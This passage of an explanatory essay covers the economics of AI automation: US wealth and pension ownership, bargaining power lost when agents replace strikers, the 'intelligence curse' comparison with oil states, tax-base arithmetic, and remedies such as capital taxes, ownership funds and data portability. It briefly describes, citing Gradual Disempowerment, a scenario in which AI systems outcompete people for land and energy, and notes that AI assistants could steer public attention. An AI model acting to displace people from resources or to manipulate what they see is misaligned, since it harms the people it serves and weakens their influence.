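The two sides also disagree about whether inequality would matter. Ben Thompson asks why anyone should mind who owns the robots if every material need is met. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousand times today's wealth while other people own galaxies, and worries mainly that wealth turns into power. According to Mowshowitz, Patel finds such a gap hard to justify even if everyone else has a real income of $10 million a year. None of this abundance automatically reaches people without capital, who depend on transfers or charity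 if their work earns less than they need to live on.

### Who owns the capital now

Who would receive capital income depends on who owns the capital. The best regular US figures on ownership are in the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which combine quarterly national totals with a detailed survey of families every three years (*Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*). The wealth shares for the quarters after a survey are partly forecasts.

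In the second quarter of 2026, the top 1% of households held 32.5% of U.S. household wealth, the highest share since the series began in 1989 (Beren 2026). The next 9% held 36.4%, the next 40% held 28.8%, and the bottom half held 2.3%. The top tenth's combined share was 69%, ten percentage points above Barr's figure of 59%. At the end of 2025, households in the top 1% had at least $12 million, while those in the bottom half had less than $264,000 (CT Mirror 2026).

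The table applies these wealth shares to the Q + H economy. It assumes that everyone earns the same wage of 1 and that each group's share of capital income equals its share of wealth.

| Group | Income per person, Q = H | Q = 9H | Q = 99H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 1.05 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Next 40% | 1.7 | 7.5 | 72 |
| Next 9% | 5.0 | 37 | 401 |
| Top 1% | 33.5 | 294 | 3,219 |

Between the first column and the last, people in the bottom half become more than five times richer, while their share of all income falls from 26% to 3%. Patel and Mowshowitz disagree about whether that counts as a gain or a loss. The table leaves out the cost of replacing worn-out and obsolete chips, which would take a large part of capital income at every level.

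Actual incomes could be even more unequal, because some kinds of wealth would gain more than others. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation. Company shares would gain more, and Beren reports that the top 1% own about 51% of shares and funds. The poorer half own 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*.

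Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for share ownership. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. If most income came from shares, it would be higher still. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise in wealth inequality mainly to three years of stock market gains. Income inequality, however, fell slightly between 2022 and 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026).

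### How far pensions spread the gains

Many people who don't think of themselves as investors own capital through a pension. In a defined contribution plan, such as a 401(k), workers own an investment account. A defined benefit plan promises them a set pension. The bottom half's shares of the two are in the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%* and *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%*. For each type of plan, the top 1%'s share in the table is the sum of the Federal Reserve's figures for the 99th to 99.9th percentiles and the top 0.1%. Pension figures are for early 2026.

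| Kind of wealth | Top 1% | Everyone in between | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and funds held directly | 51% | 48% | 1.1% |
| Defined contribution pensions | 12% | 83% | 5.2% |
| Defined benefit pensions | 7% | 91% | 2.7% |

If all capital were as widely held as defined contribution pensions, people in the bottom half would have an income of 11 when Q = 99H, instead of 5.6 with today's ownership. Those in the top 1% would have 1,169 instead of 3,219. Their income would still be about a hundred times that of people in the bottom half, rather than nearly six hundred times.

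Defined benefit pensions are widely held, but their payments are fixed in advance, so higher returns mostly benefit the employers who have to fund them. The fixed payments do protect retirees if share prices fall.

Pensions mainly help people between the bottom half and the top 1%, a group that includes many credentialed workers. An accountant near retirement may lose little when agents take over accounting, while a cleaner with no savings depends entirely on wages. A newly hired accountant is in a worse position than the one near retirement. Families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest in the United States, and the youngest families' wealth fell between 2022 and 2025 (Rugaber, 2026, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*).

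Young people have usually caught up by saving part of their wages. In the Q + H economy with Q = 99H and a 10% return, the average person's capital would be worth 990 years of wages. A newcomer who saved a fifth of their pay would save one year's wages every five years.

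## From concentrated income to concentrated power

Ordinary people have influence because they can vote, because employers need their work, and because governments need the taxes they pay on their wages. Even if most income went to a few owners, each owner would still have only one vote. But if agents make employers and governments less dependent on workers, owners could gain power without any change in the law. They could gain more by spending money on politics or by controlling what people see.

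### When a strike no longer hurts the employer

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work. They suspect that the need for human work matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society that could do without human work.

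Suppose a research firm has ten analysts who each write one report a week, and it sells the reports for $2,000 each. If the analysts strike, the firm saves $14,800 a week in wages but loses $20,000 in sales. That leaves it $5,200 a week worse off, so it has a reason to negotiate. If agents can write the reports and managers can check them for a total of $237 a report, the firm keeps its sales during a strike and comes out $12,430 a week ahead, so threatening to strike no longer gives the analysts any bargaining power.

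A license preserves this leverage for longer, because an agent can't sign for a striking surgeon. But governments can change the rules, as Utah did when it expanded its prescribing pilots after most of its medical licensing board objected.

People without this leverage can still have power. Retired people can't strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. Their votes may matter because their governments still need workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments also need police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Automating office work wouldn't by itself remove that limit on governments, since that would also take capable surveillance systems and autonomous weapons.

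Spending also gives people influence. Household consumption is about 70% of US GDP, so companies mostly make what people want to buy. If wages shrank to 1% of income, companies would have more reason to produce for owners and for each other. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay well off but lose influence over the economy. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities.

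*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. But people who see their leverage shrinking may use it while they still have it, for example by voting to limit automation.

### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future in which AI can replace workers to rentier states, whose income comes mainly from a resource such as oil. People in many of these states end up poorer than people in countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

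The argument is that taxing earnings gives governments an incentive to make people more productive. Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $12,000 and raises a person's earnings by $3,000 a year for 40 years. With a 30% tax, the government eventually gets $36,000 back. If AI does the work instead, schooling no longer raises earnings, and the government gets nothing back. The same goes for other public spending that makes people more productive.

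In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If corporate taxes reached similar shares in other countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

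AI profits are harder to tax than oil, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a think tank, links the resource curse to revenue that is too easy to get, and calls oil the easiest industry to tax. Part of the the difference is that a software company can move its profits abroad, while an oil field has to stay where it is. And if competition forces companies to pass most of the savings from agents on to customers, AI profits will be too small to fund a government.

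The record of resource-rich countries is also mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute generous welfare in countries like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Oman is evidence that an oil state may look after its people, but not that oil wealth leaves a government accountable to them.

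Norway is a better test of accountability. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and it remained one. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway fits the pattern in a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

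Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolts less threatening, and that AI, unlike oil, never runs out. The evidence from oil is still more hopeful for established democracies than the essay is. But it can't show what would happen in the extreme case, where a state needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work, because Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and its economy still needs Norwegians to work.

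### The dispute over the tax base

How soon governments would stop depending on wages is partly a question of arithmetic. Bastani and colleagues calculate what automation would do to budgets in the European Union, where governments take 37.0% of labor income and 19.6% of capital income. Leaving out cash benefits and some smaller items, and measuring everything as a share of output,

deficit = public services − 0.370 × labor share − 0.196 × capital share − consumption taxes

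Each percentage point of income that moves from labor to capital therefore adds 0.174 points to the deficit. In the main scenario, automating another 5% of private-sector tasks lowers the labor share by about 4.5 points, which adds 0.79 points to the deficit. Rising wages add another 0.09 points because public services use a lot of labor and become slightly more expensive relative to other things.

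The result depends on what governments do with public services and on who owns the new machines.

| Assumption | Change in deficit, points of output |
|---|---|
| Services grow with demand | +0.87 |
| Services stay at today's level | −1.54 |
| Services grow with demand, foreigners own the new capital and pay no tax on it | +2.9 |
| The same, but governments tax capital where firms use it | +0.8 |

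Services could grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Governments could also close the gap by letting pensions and other cash benefits grow more slowly than the economy. If benefits rose only with prices, governments would save about 2.0 points, but recipients would get none of the growth.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, takes the other side of the dispute in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, published in May 2026. It calculates that the labor share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% within one year for US tax revenue to shrink, and to 21% by the tenth year for revenue to stay below its starting level. ITIF considers this close to implausible, because the share has fallen by only about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years and displaced workers usually find other jobs.

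These results are compatible because ITIF asks whether revenue would fall in dollars, while Bastani and colleagues ask whether it would keep up with output. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, labor income grows by 2.8% and capital income by 23%, so revenue also rises, but more slowly than output.

ITIF's threshold is also too low. Revenue in its example grows from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion in a year, a rate that evidently includes inflation. With real growth of 2% a year, the same method implies that revenue would lose purchasing power by the tenth year if the labor share fell below about 39%, not 21%. But ITIF overestimates the loss by leaving out the extra tax on the capital income that replaces wages. Its point about displaced workers doesn't show that the labor share will hold steady, since the share can fall even if everyone keeps working.

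The share of government revenue that comes from wages is what matters for political power. With the European figures, taxes on labor make up 43% of revenue from the three taxes in the formula, and 40% after the main scenario. Even if the labor share fell to 10%, taxes on labor would provide about a tenth of the total, and governments would still collect consumption taxes, which people can pay only if they have money. The kind of automation that most economists model would therefore strain budgets long before it ended governments' dependence on their taxpayers.

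### Why it matters that so few people own so much

Owners can have political influence under less extreme conditions. In October 2026 Krugman argued that a falling labor share is more harmful because capital ownership is so unequal. Income that moves from labor to capital, he argued, goes disproportionately to a small group of extremely wealthy people, which strengthens their existing dominance of American politics.

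Concentrated ownership gives owners a stronger incentive to lobby. Suppose a tax break would give an industry's shareholders $10 billion a year, at a cost of $29 to each of 340 million Americans. If 100 million people owned equal stakes, each would gain $100, and hardly anyone would campaign for it. Somebody with a 4% stake would gain $400 million a year and could profitably spend millions on lobbying.

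The Economist's *How to share AI riches* (2026) values Jensen Huang's stake of nearly 4% in NVIDIA at $175 billion. If Huang spent a thousandth of that on politics, or $175 million, 1.75 million people would have to give $100 each to match it.

Krugman (2026), in *The New Inequality*, describes a change from inequality based on education to inequality based on concentrated capital ownership. If that is right, professionals would lose political influence along with income, and fewer people outside the ownership class could afford to fund opposing campaigns.

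Krugman's evidence is stronger on wealth than on politics. Data on ownership are good, but a donation's effect is hard to measure because the candidate might have won without it. Owners also disagree with each other. Chip makers, for example, benefit when AI models are cheap, but model developers don't. Owners are more likely to agree on keeping taxes on capital low.

Politics can also turn against owners. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, writes that AI would probably have done limited harm in the America of the 1950s, which had steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy. Today's inequality magnifies the harm, unless AI provokes a pushback. One sign of a pushback is that, according to The Economist, the idea of redistributing AI riches is catching on with people as different as Donald Trump and Sam Altman.

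### Control over what people see

A platform can influence people by deciding what they come across, even without persuading them of anything. In the music experiments, for example, download counts mainly affected which songs people tried.

If politics works similarly, control over distribution is mostly control over attention. That is still a lot of power, since few people vote for a candidate they have never heard of. (Teenagers choosing free songs are weak evidence about political beliefs, which people hold more firmly.)

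An AI assistant might have more influence than a ranked list because it gives one answer, leaving people less to compare. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to get more of their news and entertainment through AI systems that select, interpret and personalize it. They also warn that one kind of power can be used to gain another. For example, the tobacco industry spent money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes.

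Most audience owners wouldn't gain this kind of power. The trade newsletter's writer can influence 50,000 readers, but a platform can affect the reach of every writer who depends on it.

### How agents could spread power

Agents also let small groups do work that only large organizations could afford before. Suppose a neighborhood association with $1,000 wants to challenge a zoning plan and needs a study that takes an expert 40 hours. At the market research analyst's wage, the study costs $1,480, so the association can't challenge the plan. With an agent and five hours of checking, the study costs $237, which the association can afford.

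A property developer with $1 million can use agents too, and it still has a thousand times as much money as the association. Whether that advantage matters depends on the contest. If one sound study is enough to convince a court, the association gains a great deal, and the developer gains little from being able to buy 4,000. If both sides are using advertisements to compete for voters' attention, the developer's advantage is as large as before. If everyone sends the city council a hundred studies, the council may read only those from organizations it already knows.

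The same reasoning applies to business. Krugman notes that new technologies can destroy monopolies as well as create them. A small software company with agents may be able to build a product that once took a hundred engineers. An analyst who can run a business with a few agents has an alternative to a bad employer, and that alternative would replace some of the leverage workers lose when strikes stop working. So far, though, people in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their employers.

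Cheap production also doesn't give people control over distribution. On the stock-image site, for example, AI raised total sales but lowered the average artist's sales. The association also depends on the company that supplies its agent, which could raise the price or cut off access. Open-weight models reduce that risk. Agents are therefore most likely to spread power where good work can succeed on its merits and several suppliers offer a good enough model.

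### Taxes on capital

Several proposals aim to keep concentrated income from becoming concentrated power. None of those in the table would restore the leverage of a strike.

| Remedy | What it would limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on capital | Owners' ability to spend on politics | Less investment and possibly lower wages |
| Public ownership funds | Concentration of wealth | More power for whoever runs the fund |
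| Competition policy | Large profits and control of distribution | Duplicated training and other fixed costs |
| Portable audiences | Platforms' control over creators | Privacy risks and technical costs |

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can replace workers, a global and highly progressive tax on capital or capital income is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. It has to be global because owners could otherwise move their capital to a country with lower taxes.

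Albrecht objects that even a global tax can't stop people from saving less. Suppose savers want a 3% return after tax. With a 25% tax, an investment has to earn 4% before tax, so investments that would earn less aren't made. Workers then have less capital to work with, and their wages fall until the remaining investments earn enough. Workers therefore bear much of a tax meant for owners.

How much of the tax workers bear depends on the kind of capital. If owners can deduct depreciation, a $10,000 chip that loses 30% of its value each year has to earn $3,400 a year with the tax instead of $3,300, or 3% more. A $1 million building that lasts 40 years has to earn $65,000 a year instead of $55,000, or 18% more. In the task model, with capital doing 40% of tasks, wages would fall by about 2% if all capital were like the chip and by more than 10% if it were all like the building. Albrecht's objection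 is therefore weaker for AI hardware than for most other capital.

It also weakens as machines become better substitutes for people. In the Q + H economy, the wage is 1 however much computing there is, so a tax that discourages saving doesn't lower it directly, though wages could still grow more slowly if less computing went into research. The tax hurts workers most in the decades before that point, when they still need capital to be productive. Albrecht mentions taxes on consumption or land as alternatives. A land tax has the advantage that owners can't move land or produce less of it.

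ITIF opposes higher taxes on capital because they could slow investment in AI and research and make American companies less competitive with Chinese ones. A global tax would address the concern about competition, but only if China joined.

The rate of a wealth tax determines whether it limits political power or only raises money. Under the 2% tax on billionaires that some economists propose, a $175 billion fortune earning an 8% return would still grow by about 6% a year. *Billionaire Taxation and Wealth Redistribution* (2025) describes a tax on all assets, with rates from 0 to 90%. At 90%, that fortune would shrink to $17.5 billion.

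Smaller taxes can have large effects over time. In the model of random growth, the top 1% own 46% of wealth when fortunes outgrow the economy by 2.5% a year. If returns before tax didn't rise in response, a yearly tax of 1% on those fortunes would reduce the extra growth to 1.5% and, over decades, the top 1%'s share to 10%.

Any tax on capital also has a political drawback, because it makes governments depend more on owners and less on wage earners to fund public services. Drago and Laine fear this shift.

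### Ownership funds

A public fund gives people a share of capital itself. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose one that would collect a levy on the value that AI and robots add. Companies with large public research grants, computing subsidies or government contracts would also give it 1–5% of their shares. The fund would pay every citizen a dividend, as Alaska does from its oil fund, and help displaced workers.

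The shares alone would bring in little at first. If a company worth $1.8 trillion gave the fund 5% of its shares, the fund would receive $90 billion, or about $265 per American. Paying out 4% a year would give each person about $11 annually. At the same rate, Norway's fund could pay each Norwegian about $12,000 a year.

A much larger fund could greatly raise low incomes if machines did most of the work. In the Q + H economy with Q = 99H, people in the bottom half have an average income of 5.6. If a fund took ownership of a tenth of everyone's capital and divided the income equally, their average income would rise to 15.

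The levy would be hard to administer. Syed and colleagues want a ledger to record how much of each product's value came from people, AI, robots, data and other capital. When an agent drafts a market report and an analyst corrects it, no accounting rule can determine exactly how much each contributed, and the company would have a strong incentive to credit the analyst.

Kulveit and colleagues have a more basic concern about redistribution. If people live on payments from the state, the state gains economic leverage over them just as they lose their leverage over the state. Giving citizens personally owned shares would reduce this danger, but some people would sell theirs, and ownership could become concentrated again.

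### Competition policy and portable audiences

Competition policy works before the money reaches owners. In the example of the $100 service, competition at every stage leaves the $70 of savings with customers, so owners have no extra profit to spend on politics. Regulators could block mergers or bar cloud companies from favoring their own AI models. But more developers then have to pay for training, so each has to charge more to break even.

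Portability rules are meant to weaken platforms' hold over audiences without breaking up the platforms. Since July 2026, Utah Code's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) has required social media companies to let users in the state take their data, including their posts and their connections to other people, to another service. Companies must also let services exchange data with a user's permission, so that people on one service can follow what someone posts on another. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation. Harvard's Ash Center compares this portability to keeping a phone number after changing providers.

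A creator's audience is harder to move than a phone number. From July 2027, the law will require a company to get other users' consent before including their data in someone else's transfer. If a tenth of a creator's 100,000 followers agree, the creator can transfer the data of only those 10,000. The consent rule protects followers' privacy but makes the creator more dependent on the old platform. The law also doesn't require the new service to accept the data, and it lets companies keep their ranking systems secret, so a creator who moves may reach few of those 10,000.

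The law covers only services whose content comes mainly from their users. An AI assistant that writes its own answers would probably fall outside it, even if it became the main way people find creators.
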